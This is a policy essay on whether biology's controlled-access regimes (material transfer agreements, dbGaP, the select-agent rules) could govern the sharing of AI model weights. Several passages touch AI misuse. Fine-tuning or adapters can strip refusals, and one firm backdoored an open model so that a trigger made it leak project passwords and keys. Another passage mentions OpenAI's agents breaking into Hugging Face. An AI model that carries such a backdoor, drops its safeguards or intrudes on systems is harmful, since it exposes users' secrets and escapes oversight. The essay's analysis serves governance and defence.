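# Controlled Access to Hazardous and Sensitive Research Materials, and What It Offers for Sharing AI Model Weights

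## What other sciences restrict, and why AI weights raise the same question

Controlled access is the practice of giving research material to approved people under certain conditions, rather than to everyone or no one. Microbiologists work this way with dangerous pathogens, and medical and social researchers do so with records about real people. The custodian, the body that holds the material, decides who may use it and for what. The weights of a trained AI model now raise the same question. They are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has the file can run the model, alter it and copy it.

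Outsiders can best check a claim about a model if they have its weights, because they then know exactly what they are testing and can look inside the model. But a developer who shares the weights has no reliable way of getting them back. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that openly released models come with "no undo button". According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), an open release is irreversible because people who download the weights can modify them, host them independently and pass them on without the developer's knowledge.

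Too much caution also does harm. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that tight access can delay safety research while models are still fairly safe to study, and that it leaves decisions about the technology to a small number of people. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Hugging Face, the main site for publishing models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026. Its staff used open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) for part of the work, because the safeguards on the leading closed models misclassified their reverse engineering as an attack.

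### What it takes to check a claim about a model

A language model's weights determine the probability it assigns to each possible next word. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and stuffs an old sweater to use instead. A researcher with the weights can see whether the model gives "leaves", an odd but workable filling, a higher probability than "water", while a researcher with only a chat window sees one finished answer.

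Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, which changes its weights. A group might fine-tune a general model to improve its performance in a language with little text online. The same procedure can remove a model's refusals, at little cost according to Özcan and colleagues. They also cite a study in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by accident.

Scientists use "reproduction" and "replication" loosely, sometimes in opposite senses. This section uses the distinction in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). Reproduction reruns the original analysis on the original material. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026), for instance, used four open-weight models, so another team can download the same models and ask them the same questions. Replication tests the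 claim with new material or methods. For example, a team might write its own questions and choose other models. A restriction on weights therefore hinders reproduction more than replication, which can often go ahead with a different model. The exception is a claim about one particular model, such as whether it will help a user make a weapon.

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tried to rerun outsiders' studies of commercial models, starting with 85 papers from two 2024 software-engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's services, 18 of those came with code and data that looked complete, and only five were fit to run. The team partly reproduced two of the five and fully reproduced none. One of the original papers reported that GPT-4 translated Python programs into other languages correctly 79.9% of the time,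 but over 15 reruns the best average was 56%. That paper did not record which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to pick one.

Published weights would have prevented only a minority of these failures. Fifty of the 85 papers could not be reproduced because their code or data was missing or too incomplete. The only obstacle specific to commercial models was that the provider had retired them, which affected at least four of the 18 studies that had looked promising.

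Michaelov and colleagues make the argument for weights more carefully, by asking what each kind of claim requires. They find three obstacles with closed models:

- The provider may change or withdraw the model. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions.
- An outsider cannot separate the model from the hidden instructions, filters and search tools that the provider has wrapped around it.
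- The interface conceals most of the probabilities and all of the model's internal states.

Michaelov and colleagues argue that a closed model is good enough to show that something is possible, or to produce an answer that others can verify, such as a mathematical proof. It would be suitable for measuring a model's performance or comparing it with another only if the provider fixed these problems, and they know of no provider that has. They say a closed model cannot be used to study the mechanism inside it.

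The weights are sometimes not enough, because a researcher who suspects that a model saw the test questions in training also needs the training data. Researchers can sometimes run a check that needs the weights without having their own copy. Michaelov and colleagues point to the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American service that lets researchers read the internal states of widely used open-weight models without running the models on their own machines. So far it serves public models, but the same design could in principle serve a model whose weights are not public.

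### Three hazards

Custodians restrict material for three quite different reasons, and a safeguard that answers one may do nothing for another.

Misuse means that somebody uses the material to hurt other people, as a terrorist might use a virus. The natural safeguard is for the custodian to check who the holders are, limit where they may keep the material and inspect them. The custodian can also weaken the material, as when a laboratory ships a strain that no longer causes disease. The nearest counterpart to weakening for AI models is at an early stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, cites work in which developers filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's initial training data. The model was then over ten times more resistant to acquiring hazardous biological capabilities through fine-tuning than models given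 only the usual later safety training. Nobody yet knows which capabilities the method works for.

Privacy risks are different because they fall on the people the data describe. Vetting researchers helps less here, because an honest, well-qualified researcher can still publish a table in which a patient's age and rare disease identify her to her neighbours. The custodian therefore has to restrict what leaves its custody, by removing identifying details, keeping the records in a controlled place, or checking results before publication.

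Owners also restrict materials to protect their property, even when those materials may be harmless to everyone else. They usually rely on contracts and security against theft. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against organised cybercriminals and insiders who might steal weights, and RAND's researchers think developers could put them in place within six to twelve months. These controls protect the developer's own copy but do not stop a lawful recipient from breaking the terms of a contract. The terms themselves may offer weak protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it.

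Weights can raise all three hazards at once, for instance when a company has trained a capable model on hospital records. Outsiders also find it hard to tell which hazard a developer is worried about. Michaelov and colleagues attribute much of the secrecy around commercial models to competition. The reason matters for access because a confidentiality agreement should be enough to let in an outside team if the worry is property, but probably not if it is misuse.

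### A virus stock, a health dataset and a weights file

The choice of safeguard also depends on how the material behaves once somebody else has it.

| | Virus stock | Health dataset | Weights file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a holder copy it without trace? | Sometimes, but only by growing more in a laboratory | Yes, with one command | Yes, with one command |
| Does using it take special skill or equipment? | Yes, both | Little: a computer and some statistics | It varies: a rented chip for a small model, many chips for the largest |
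| Can the custodian recall it? | In part: an inspector can watch the holder destroy it | Only on the holder's word | Only on the holder's word, and not at all after public release |
| Can the custodian trace it? | In part: through stock records and genetic comparison of samples | Rarely, once a copy has left | Rarely: a signature can confirm the original file but cannot locate copies |

The virus column is less reassuring than it looks. A technician who grows a culture from a shared vial leaves the vial much as it was, and for some viruses a skilled laboratory can rebuild the agent from its published genetic sequence without a vial. Most of the public's protection comes from what the second row describes. Growing a dangerous virus takes training, containment equipment and time, and is difficult to do without colleagues noticing.

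For weights that barrier is lower, because a thief can rent hardware far more easily than acquire a virologist's training, and it varies more from model to model. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that running a model on one's own machines can take substantial computing power and expertise, but they add that hosting services have become cheap and that standard software handles much of the work. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face were about 400 times the size of others, so the difficulty of running them differs widely. Altering a small model takes few resources. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports an experiment in which the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and one rented chip to hide a backdoor in a model from Alibaba. When the firm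 ran the altered model through a coding tool, a trigger caused it to leak a project's passwords and keys.

Companies have begun to look for a technical way to recall weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a scheme from the firm OPAQUE that ties weights to approved machines, so that a copy elsewhere should be useless. The public demonstration runs on synthetic evidence instead of real chips, so the scheme is more a proposal than a working means of recall.

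Microsoft and NVIDIA, in guidance covered by Help Net Security, advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature, which shows that the file they received matches the one the developer published. This check verifies the file's origin, but the developer cannot use it to trace who else has the file. Anyone who fine-tunes, merges or compresses the model also produces a new file that no longer matches. If they then run it on private hardware, the developer cannot see how it is used either.

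A weights file can be copied as easily as a dataset, but the gravest fear about it, misuse against strangers, is the one that led governments to restrict access to viruses. This is the main difficulty in borrowing from either field. Restrictions on a given model may also be useful for a much shorter time than restrictions on a dangerous pathogen, which stays dangerous for decades. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, so anyone may soon be able to download something comparable to a restricted model. This suggests that the case for restriction is strongest for the newest models and that controls on older ones could lapse.

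### The 2019 proposals, and four positions

Machine-learning researchers were already looking to biosafety for help in 2019. In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) examined software that fakes voices, faces and text. They distinguished research that produces a ready-made tool for harm, research that produces detailed material such as code or a trained model, and research that only draws attention to a harmful idea. The remedies differ and can conflict. Publicity about voice cloning may alert fraudsters, but it may also push telephone companies to make callers' numbers harder to fake. Ovadya and Whittlestone also described an "access ratchet", in which a capability becomes much harder to contain once it is easy to use and has proved profitable to misuse.

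They borrowed graded safety levels from biosafety, along with an outside body to assign the levels, a safety officer in each laboratory, and audits at random times. They borrowed coordinated disclosure from information security, where the finder of a flaw keeps it quiet until the maker has had a chance to repair it. They also borrowed case-by-case scrutiny from the boards that review research on human subjects, including light treatment for low risks and the power to suspend a project after approval.

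Ovadya and Whittlestone turned these into options for release. A developer could let people request access one at a time, or could have people and organisations audited once and then cleared for everything at a given safety level. Researchers who received requests for their models were trying to work out whether the applicant was malicious, often by what Ovadya and Whittlestone called "error-prone ad-hoc Googling", and the two recommended that funders pay for prototype vetting systems. None of their distribution options had researchers come to the model and use it without taking a copy. They acknowledged that they had not examined whether the practices of other fields are widely followed or do more good than harm.

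Four positions on sharing AI weights follow from the comparison with those fields. The first is to share copies under contract, as laboratories do when they send each other biological samples under a material transfer agreement. The second is to license the holders, as the US government does for certain pathogens and toxins under its select-agent rules. The third is for a custodian to keep the weights in place and admit approved researchers to a secure computing system, as many data custodians do under a framework known as the five safes. The fourth is that no precedent fits, because weights are information and their status in American law is unsettled. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech but wants free-speech protections in any licensing regime regardless.

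A developer can use different options for different models. Kembery and colleagues divide an access decision into which part of the model is offered, what the recipient may do with it, and who the recipient is. Under that scheme, a company could publish the weights of a small model, send a larger one to a few universities under contract, and let outside auditors examine its most capable model only on the company's machines.

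## Sharing copies under contract: material transfer and data use agreements

The simplest way to let outsiders check a result is to send them the material under a contract. Biologists have shared cells, DNA and viruses this way for decades, and an AI developer could do the same with model weights.

The main attraction of sharing a copy of the weights is that the researcher who receives it does not need permission for each experiment. She can fine-tune the model, read its internal states, and rerun a test two years later on exactly the same file, provided she keeps to the contract. A copy also removes the three obstacles that Michaelov and colleagues found with closed models.

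Contracts are also cheap. The custodian does not have to run a secure computing system for visitors or check results before visitors take them away. Universities already employ people to read and sign these agreements.

The weakness of a contract is that it depends on the recipient keeping its word or the custodian discovering a breach. Recipients have broken UK Biobank's contract for health data, and somebody leaked Meta's LLaMA weights about a week after the company began offering them to approved researchers in 2023. A developer who shares weights this way accepts some risk of a leak in exchange for better science, which is easier to defend for some models than for others.

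### The 1995 agreement

A material transfer agreement (MTA) is a contract under which one institution sends research material to another and limits its use and onward transfer. American institutions used to negotiate many of these one shipment at a time. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, described the resulting problems in the notice that introduced its *Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* (1995). Negotiations dragged on, and some providers demanded rights to the recipient's inventions or wanted to approve papers before publication. Some researchers could not get the material at all.

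The 1995 agreement offered standard terms instead. An institution signs a master agreement once, and each later shipment needs only a short letter that identifies the material and is signed by the people responsible. Signatories may still negotiate special terms for material of unusual value. AUTM, the association of university technology-transfer staff, keeps the list of signatories. On its *Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* page, AUTM warns that it does not vouch for the authority of the officials who signed, so a provider can learn from the list who has accepted the terms but little about whether they are trustworthy.

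The drafters had to settle who owns what once a recipient has grown, changed or used the material. They called the sending organisation the provider and the receiving organisation the recipient, and sorted everything else into five categories.

| Category | What it covers | Example | Who owns it | May the recipient pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original material | What the provider ships | A vial of cells | Provider | No |
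| Progeny | Unmodified descendants | Virus grown from the virus | Provider | No |
| Unmodified derivatives | An unmodified working part of the original, or a product that it makes | A protein made from the supplied DNA | Provider | No |
| Modifications | Things the recipient makes that contain the material | The supplied cells with an extra gene | Recipient, except for the material inside | To non-profit institutions for research and teaching, on equally protective terms; for commercial purposes only with the provider's written consent |
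| Other substances | Things the recipient makes by using the material that contain none of it | An antibody raised against a supplied protein | Recipient | Yes, freely |

In the contract, "material" means the first three categories together. It includes progeny because a recipient could otherwise give away the second generation of a virus and claim to have kept the original.

The recipient may use the material only for teaching and academic research in the named scientist's laboratory. The scientist needs the provider's written consent to share it with anyone outside the laboratory, including colleagues at her own institution, and must refer outside requests to the provider. In return, the provider agrees to supply other scientists who want to replicate her work, as far as stocks allow and if they cover the expense. Without that promise, the ban on onward transfer could prevent others from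 checking her results. The provider also cannot use the agreement to block or delay publication.

When the research ends, the recipient must stop using the material and return or destroy what remains, as the provider directs. The recipient may destroy any modifications or keep them under the same terms. Either side can end the agreement on thirty days' notice, but a provider that does so without good cause must allow up to a year for research in progress if the recipient asks. The agreement also ends if the material becomes generally available elsewhere, such as through a catalogue. The recipient must then follow only the least restrictive terms on which the material is available.

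The agreement does not provide for inspections, security standards or reports of lost material. Much of the text is about ownership, patents and commercial use, and the recipient takes on most of the liability for harm. The agreement therefore addresses concerns about property reasonably well, but it is weak protection against misuse. If the material is a dangerous pathogen, most of the protection has to come from other laws, which the recipient promises to obey.

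### How Addgene made signing routine

Even a standard contract needs signatures from two institutions, and a popular material may attract hundreds of requests. Addgene is a non-profit repository that stores and distributes plasmids for the laboratories that made them. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells.

Addgene's main contribution has been to cut paperwork. As Leeson explains in *The MTA at Addgene*, the depositing institution signs one agreement, which counts as its signature on every later request for that plasmid. A scientist who wants the plasmid acknowledges the terms, her institution signs the transfer agreement, usually online, and Addgene ships the sample. Addgene is not a party to the contract. The depositor chooses the terms, usually the 1995 terms, though some institutions prefer a more permissive contract that also allows commercial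 use.

Between 2004 and 2023, Addgene handled 784,795 agreements with 8,798 organisations in 111 countries. More than half came in the last five years, at about 89,000 a year. This is good evidence that standard contracts are practical on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence that recipients obey them, because Leeson gives no figures on breaches and the typical plasmid is not very dangerous if misused.

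The system also records which institutions have received which materials. Addgene's *Technology Transfer Overview* describes accounts in which an institution can see its incoming and outgoing materials and copies of the signed agreements. A similar repository for weights could hold files from many developers under a few standard contracts and record which institution received which version. Hugging Face already lets developers put a model behind a request form, but each developer sets its own terms.

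### A controlled download from dbGaP

The 1995 agreement hardly touches privacy, so custodians of data about people use stricter contracts, known as data use agreements. One of the most developed covers dbGaP, the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, an NIH archive of genetic and health data from research studies. NIH's *Supporting Statement A* (2026) and the contract itself describe a process with five main steps:

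1. The institution that collected the data certifies how others may use it, given what the participants consented to.
2. A researcher who wants a copy describes her project in a paragraph or two. She names the datasets, her collaborators and an IT director who will take responsibility for security. She must be a permanent employee at roughly the level of a tenure-track professor, so postdoctoral researchers and students can work under her but cannot apply.
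3. A signing official, who has the legal authority to bind the institution, approves the request.
4. A data access committee of federal employees reviews it and decides.
5. The researcher gets access for one year. She must then report on her work and either renew the project or close it.

Under the contract, NIH gives access for the approved project only, and researchers must apply again to study a new question. Users may not try to identify participants, sell the data or pass them to anyone outside the approved request. NIH posts each researcher's name and project on a public website. Users must report a breach within 24 hours of identifying it and send a detailed written account within three business days of that notice. At close-out they must destroy all copies of the data and anything derived from them, except for the encrypted minimum needed to support published findings or meet record-keeping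 rules. A researcher who moves to another university must close the project and apply again from there.

This is slower than Addgene's process, and some of the delay protected no one. Outside collaborators used to file separate, identical applications, but NIH's new application system lets them join a single one.

Since 25 January 2025, users signing new or renewed agreements have also had to attest that their systems meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive government information on outside computers. COGR, an association of research universities, describes it as stricter than the previous standard. But an attestation is only the institution's own statement, and according to the University of Kentucky's *QA from NIH Security Best Practices* (2025), NIH told users that an institution could attest before it fully complied if it had a plan to reach full compliance.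 The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, has recommended that NIH monitor researchers' compliance proactively, which suggests that NIH's monitoring had not kept up with the requirements in its agreements.

NIH (2025) cites that recommendation in a draft policy that would set a minimum for controlled access. Custodians would have to review requests in advance, authenticate the applicant's identity, restrict sharing with certain countries and apply a security standard. A repository would not count as controlled access if it only asks users to register, or if its guidance on use is not binding. Some gated weights would not meet this minimum, because Hugging Face lets developers approve every applicant automatically.

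### Fine-tuned and distilled models

The 1995 terms concern physical substances, so lawyers would have to redraft them for weights. Their categories are still useful because they show where a contract for weights might have gaps.

An exact copy of the file corresponds to progeny and still belongs to the provider. A fine-tuned model fits the definition of a modification fairly well, because the recipient made it and it incorporates the original. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so most of what the model has learned stays in place.

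If a fine-tuned model counts as a modification, the 1995 terms are too loose for hazardous weights, because the recipient could send it to other non-profit institutions, on equally protective terms, without asking the provider. Biologists usually have to do real laboratory work to make a modification, but a recipient of weights could train them for a few more minutes and pass on a model that is practically the same as the original. A developer worried about misuse would have to put fine-tuned models under the same ban as exact copies.

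Adapters are harder to classify. Researchers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small additional file, called an adapter, that works only with those weights. An adapter contains none of the original weights, so under the 1995 definitions it belongs with the "other substances" that the recipient may distribute freely. That seems fine if the adapter improves the model's Welsh, but it is a problem if the adapter removes the model's refusals, because anyone else with a copy of the weights could then use it.

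Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and whether the new model is a "derivative" depends on which contract we follow. Under the 1995 agreement, a product that the material makes, such as a protein from supplied DNA, is an unmodified derivative. Text that a model generates looks similar, so the provider might claim it. But a new model trained on that text does not contain the original weights, and usually contains none of the text except passages it has memorised, so it seems closer to the "other substances". NIH also stated that the agreement gives providers no "reach-through" rights, meaning property rights in products that the recipient develops by using the material. A developer who wants to prevent distillation would need to add an explicit ban.

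NIH takes almost the opposite approach to data. Its *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies generative models developed from controlled-access data, and their parameters, as "data derivatives". Researchers may share such a model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and must delete it when the project closes. NIH set these limits because a model might disclose the data used to develop it. The rule is interim, and in May 2025 NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* asked how researchers could share such models safely.

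A contract for weights could borrow this broad definition and cover any model trained on the original's outputs. But it would then also cover harmless work, such as a small classifier that a researcher trained on the model's answers. I expect many universities would resist such a term, as they resisted reach-through rights, so developers should probably keep it for cases where distillation would carry over a dangerous ability.

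### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, is the best-known scientific model with weights available on request. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. Its release caused a dispute in May 2024, when *Nature* published the paper without the code or the weights, although the journal normally expects authors to provide code. The paper included pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps), and researchers could run a limited number of predictions a day on a website.

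Many scientists protested in an open letter that readers and reviewers could not properly test the paper's claims. *Nature*'s editors defended their decision, partly by arguing that companies do much of the world's research and often do not publish it in journals. Within days of publication, Google DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months.

It did so in November 2024. Anyone could download the code, but academics had to request the weights through a form, and the company approved requests at its own discretion. As under the 1995 agreement, recipients could use the material only for non-commercial purposes and could not pass the weights to other organisations. The company also explicitly banned one kind of distillation by forbidding recipients to train similar models on AlphaFold 3's predictions. Commercial interest probably explains much of this, because Isomorphic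 Labs uses the technology to design drugs.

By then other groups were already rebuilding the model from the published description. Chai Discovery, a start-up, released a comparable model called Chai-1 in September 2024, before academics could get the original weights. Baidu and ByteDance produced their own versions. In November researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, with code and weights under a licence that allows commercial use.

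In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023), Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues had given reasons to expect something like this. They pointed out that academic and start-up laboratories across the world build such models, which need far less computing than large language models. They estimated that RoseTTAFold, a popular open model for predicting protein structures, would cost about $10,000 to train. AlphaFold 3 needed considerably more computing, but a well-funded rival could still afford it.

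The request form let academics reproduce AlphaFold 3's results with the original weights, although six months late. The form did little to keep the capability scarce, because others could build their own models from the published method. This might not happen with a frontier language model, which costs far more to train and whose developer usually publishes much less about how it was made.

### Medical language models on PhysioNet

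PhysioNet, a repository run from MIT, has applied a data use agreement to model weights. Its best-known dataset, MIMIC, contains de-identified records of patients at a Boston hospital, many of them in intensive care. To download it, researchers must verify their identity, complete a course on research involving human data and sign an agreement not to identify patients or share the records. PhysioNet uses the same procedure for some language models trained on the hospital's notes, including Clinical-T5, from 2023, and Me-LLaMA, a 2024 family of medical models built on Meta's Llama 2.

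A model might reproduce passages from its training notes. Putting the model under the same conditions as the notes is a good solution, because a researcher who already has the notes learns little more about the patients from the model. It also required few new procedures. However, researchers released ClinicalBERT, an earlier and smaller model trained on MIMIC notes, for anyone to download.

This is a good precedent for weights that are sensitive because of their training data, but it helps much less with misuse. Meeting PhysioNet's conditions shows that a researcher has learned how to handle patients' records, but the conditions were never meant to test whether she could be trusted with a model that might help someone build a weapon.

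### Verified downloads for credentialed researchers

Özcan and colleagues propose extending this approach to the most capable AI models. Most models could stay open. When a model exceeded a defined safety threshold but offered clear scientific benefits, its developer would let only credentialed researchers download it, following the example of dbGaP and UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that withholds the raw weights. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that developers would have to pay for the infrastructure and monitoring, and that some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

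They give the idea only a short passage, and a working scheme would have to settle several things that dbGaP's contract already covers, including who decides on requests. Federal employees decide on requests to dbGaP, whereas Google DeepMind judged the requests for its own model. A company in that position could turn away its critics or competitors. An independent committee would avoid the conflict of interest, but somebody would have to appoint and fund it.

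Credentials are another difficulty. dbGaP's rules about permanent posts and signing officials ensure that an institution is responsible for each user, but similar rules would exclude many independent researchers who study AI safety. Security may be harder still, because each approved download adds another place from which the weights could be stolen, and few universities could readily implement anything like the 262 controls that RAND proposes for developers. A scheme might have to start with a few well-protected institutions, which would make it less useful for opening models to outside scrutiny.

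Verified downloads should work better than the public licence terms that Özcan and colleagues distrust, because the developer knows who has a copy and the recipient has something to lose. At dbGaP, recipients have a lot to lose, since NIH can suspend a user's access to all the controlled genomic datasets at once. A developer with a single model has much less leverage. Several developers could get closer to NIH's leverage if they shared a repository and agreed that a breach of one contract would end access to all their models. Even then, the penalty would come after the leak, so the arrangement is hard to justify if one stolen copy of a model could do catastrophic harm.

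## Licensing the holders: the select-agent rules

Governments regulate material that could kill large numbers of people rather than leaving safety to contracts between laboratories. An American laboratory needs federal permission to have certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, and everyone who works with them needs approval too. A government could license the holders of dangerous model weights in much the same way.

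The first reason to license holders is that the people who would fall ill in an outbreak are not parties to a material transfer agreement. If a university breaks the agreement, the provider can sue over its own losses, but those people never signed anything. Provider and recipient may therefore both accept risks that the public would refuse. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study that compares the security rules for American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, similarly argues that a firm may spend too little on security when a breach would mainly hurt other people.

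Governments also have powers that private custodians lack. They can search criminal records before approving somebody, send inspectors without warning, and prosecute a thief who never signed a contract. A register of holders also shows investigators where to start after an incident. Licensing costs a lot per laboratory, so it suits material that few people need and that would be exceptionally dangerous if misused. The most capable AI models may fit that description, at least for the first months after training.

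### From a mail order to a licensing law

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with ties to white supremacist groups, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail from the American Type Culture Collection, a large repository of microbes. He used the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. Prosecutors charged him with fraud because an American could then legally own plague bacteria unless he meant to use them as a weapon.

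Congress responded in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 by ordering the health department to list dangerous agents and regulate their shipment. Laboratories had to register if they sent or received a listed agent, but not if they only stored one.

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI had to find out which laboratories held the strain, and the government had no complete register of them. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at an army laboratory. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

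In 2002, Congress extended the rules to possession and use through the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, and the FBI began to check everyone who wanted access. These checks would probably have stopped Harris. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the checks would have done much less to stop him, because he was an experienced scientist with a legitimate reason to work with anthrax.

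### One shipment of plague bacteria

If a vaccine group at one university wants plague bacteria from a laboratory at another, both universities must deal with the Federal Select Agent Program, which is run jointly by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). In 2024, the program approved two transfers that included plague bacteria.

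The group first checks the government's list, which had 68 entries at the end of 2024, including Ebola virus, ricin and several diseases of crops and livestock. CDC regulates the agents that threaten people, APHIS regulates those that threaten animals or plants, and the two share responsibility for agents such as anthrax that threaten both people and animals. Small amounts of some toxins are exempt, so a lead researcher may hold up to a gram of ricin without registering. Model weights have no comparable harmless quantity, because one copy is enough to run the model as often as the holder likes.

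Since plague bacteria are on the list, the vaccine group's university must register. It tells the programme which agents it wants, who will handle them, in which rooms and for what work. Inspectors then visit, and the university receives a certificate once it meets the requirements. The certificate normally lasts three years and covers only what the application described. If a scientist wants to change her research objectives, the university must ask for an amendment. The programme approved 960 amendments of all kinds in 2024. It also approved seven new registrations, one of which had been pending since 2019.

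The university must appoint a responsible official with the authority to act on its behalf. This person submits the paperwork, inspects the laboratories every year and reports accidents. The job is much broader than that of a dbGaP signing official, who does not have to inspect laboratories.

Everyone who will have access then needs a security risk assessment from the FBI, which searches electronic records for disqualifying grounds set by Congress. These include a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, being in the country unlawfully, and citizenship of a country that the US government designates as a sponsor of terrorism (permanent residents are exempt from this last one). The search does not assess whether a scientist is competent or whether her project is sensible. Approval lasts three years. In 2024, the programme granted 4,210 approvals and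 the FBI identified 18 people as barred. Four of the 18 appealed, and none succeeded.

The two universities can now ask for permission to move the bacteria. If the recipient's registration covers them, the programme issues an authorisation that expires after 30 days. The recipient must report the package's arrival within two business days, and must notify the programme if it is damaged or more than 48 hours late. If the vaccine group later wants to send the bacteria or their descendants to a third laboratory, the process starts again, whereas the 1995 agreement required only the provider's written consent. The programme approved 231 transfers in 2024, a tiny fraction of the number Addgene handles in a year.

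The university must keep an inventory of its stored vials of bacteria and record who removes them, when and why. A National Academies committee concluded in 2009 that counting vials gives a false sense of security, because a thief can steal a trace amount and grow more. Counting copies of a weights file would be even less useful, but logging who opened the file and how much data left the machine would help.

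Inspectors return when the certificate comes up for renewal and may visit in between, sometimes unannounced. The Federal Select Agent Program issued 197 final inspection reports in 2024, all within its target of 30 business days. A laboratory with serious failings can agree a corrective action plan with the programme. If it declines, it has 30 days to fix the failings before it risks losing its registration. The programme can also refer a laboratory for fines or notify the FBI. Anyone who knowingly holds a select agent without registering faces up to five years in prison. In 2007 CDC stopped all of Texas A&M University's work with select agents after the university failed to report a worker's infection, and the university paid $1 million the following year.

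Permission to hold an agent does not cover every experiment with it. Researchers need separate approval, for example, to make a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors or vets rely on, or to combine certain genes from the SARS virus with the virus that causes Covid-19. The programme received two such requests in 2024 and approved both. A regulator could treat fine-tuning the same way, letting licensed researchers do most of it without separate approval but requiring approval for work on, say, a model's knowledge of pathogens.

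### Tier 1 agents and weakened strains

Until 2012 the rules treated most select agents alike. Executive Order 13546, which President Obama issued in 2010, called for security that matched each agent's risk of misuse, theft, loss and accidental release, and told agencies to limit the damage to legitimate research. The two departments responded by creating Tier 1 for agents that could cause mass casualties or devastate the economy if used deliberately. At the end of 2024, Tier 1 covered 14 of the 68 entries, including those that cause plague, anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease.

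A laboratory with Tier 1 agents must assess each person's suitability before granting access and throughout the time they have it. It also needs three physical barriers around the agent. Guards or police must be able to respond to an alarm within about 15 minutes, or the barriers must be strong enough to hold an intruder until they arrive. Of these rules, the suitability checks bear most directly on a case like Ivins's, because colleagues may notice a change in behaviour that would never appear in a criminal record.

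The rules are also lighter for weaker material. A researcher may ask the programme to exclude a weakened strain. If it agrees, it publishes the decision, and any laboratory can then use the strain without registering. The Sterne strain of anthrax, which farmers use to vaccinate livestock, is excluded. But in 2024 the programme refused the only new request to APHIS, which was for a weakened African swine fever virus.

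Excluding weakened strains carries some risk. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died after catching an excluded strain of plague in his laboratory. The strain was weak because it took up iron poorly, and Casadaban had an undiagnosed condition that left excess iron in his blood. Regulators kept another weak anthrax strain, Pasteur, on the list partly because a laboratory could combine it with Sterne to recreate the virulent form.

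If a researcher restores a strain's virulence, the rules apply to it again. A licence for weights could use the same principle. A developer might release a model freely after filtering dangerous biology out of its training data, while the law would still restrict any version that had regained dangerous biological abilities. But enforcement would depend on somebody noticing, and restoring those abilities may take only some data and a few rented chips. A regulator should therefore ask for evidence that skilled testers tried and failed to restore them, using both fine-tuning and adapters.

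### The figures for 2024 and the changes since

In July 2026 the newest annual report on CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* page was the one for 2024.

| | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230, of which 119 held Tier 1 agents |
| People approved for access | 8,902 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Thefts reported | 0 |
| Losses reported | 9 |
| Releases reported | 273 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

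One laboratory found its missing material, and the Federal Select Agent Program attributed the other eight losses to poor records, such as a vial that somebody had used without updating the inventory.

The programme defines a release broadly enough to include a needlestick or a bite from an infected animal. Of the 273 releases, 83 came from registered laboratories and 190 from unregistered ones, which can encounter a select agent unexpectedly in a patient's sample. Afterwards, 945 people received medical checks or treatment, 876 of them after releases from unregistered laboratories, and nobody fell ill.

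The programme adds that since 2003 no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory. Casadaban's death does not contradict this, since his strain was excluded from the rules. This is a good safety record but weaker evidence about security. Laboratories report their own losses, so the figures omit any theft that nobody noticed, and attempts to steal a pathogen are probably so rare that a year without one is little evidence of good security.

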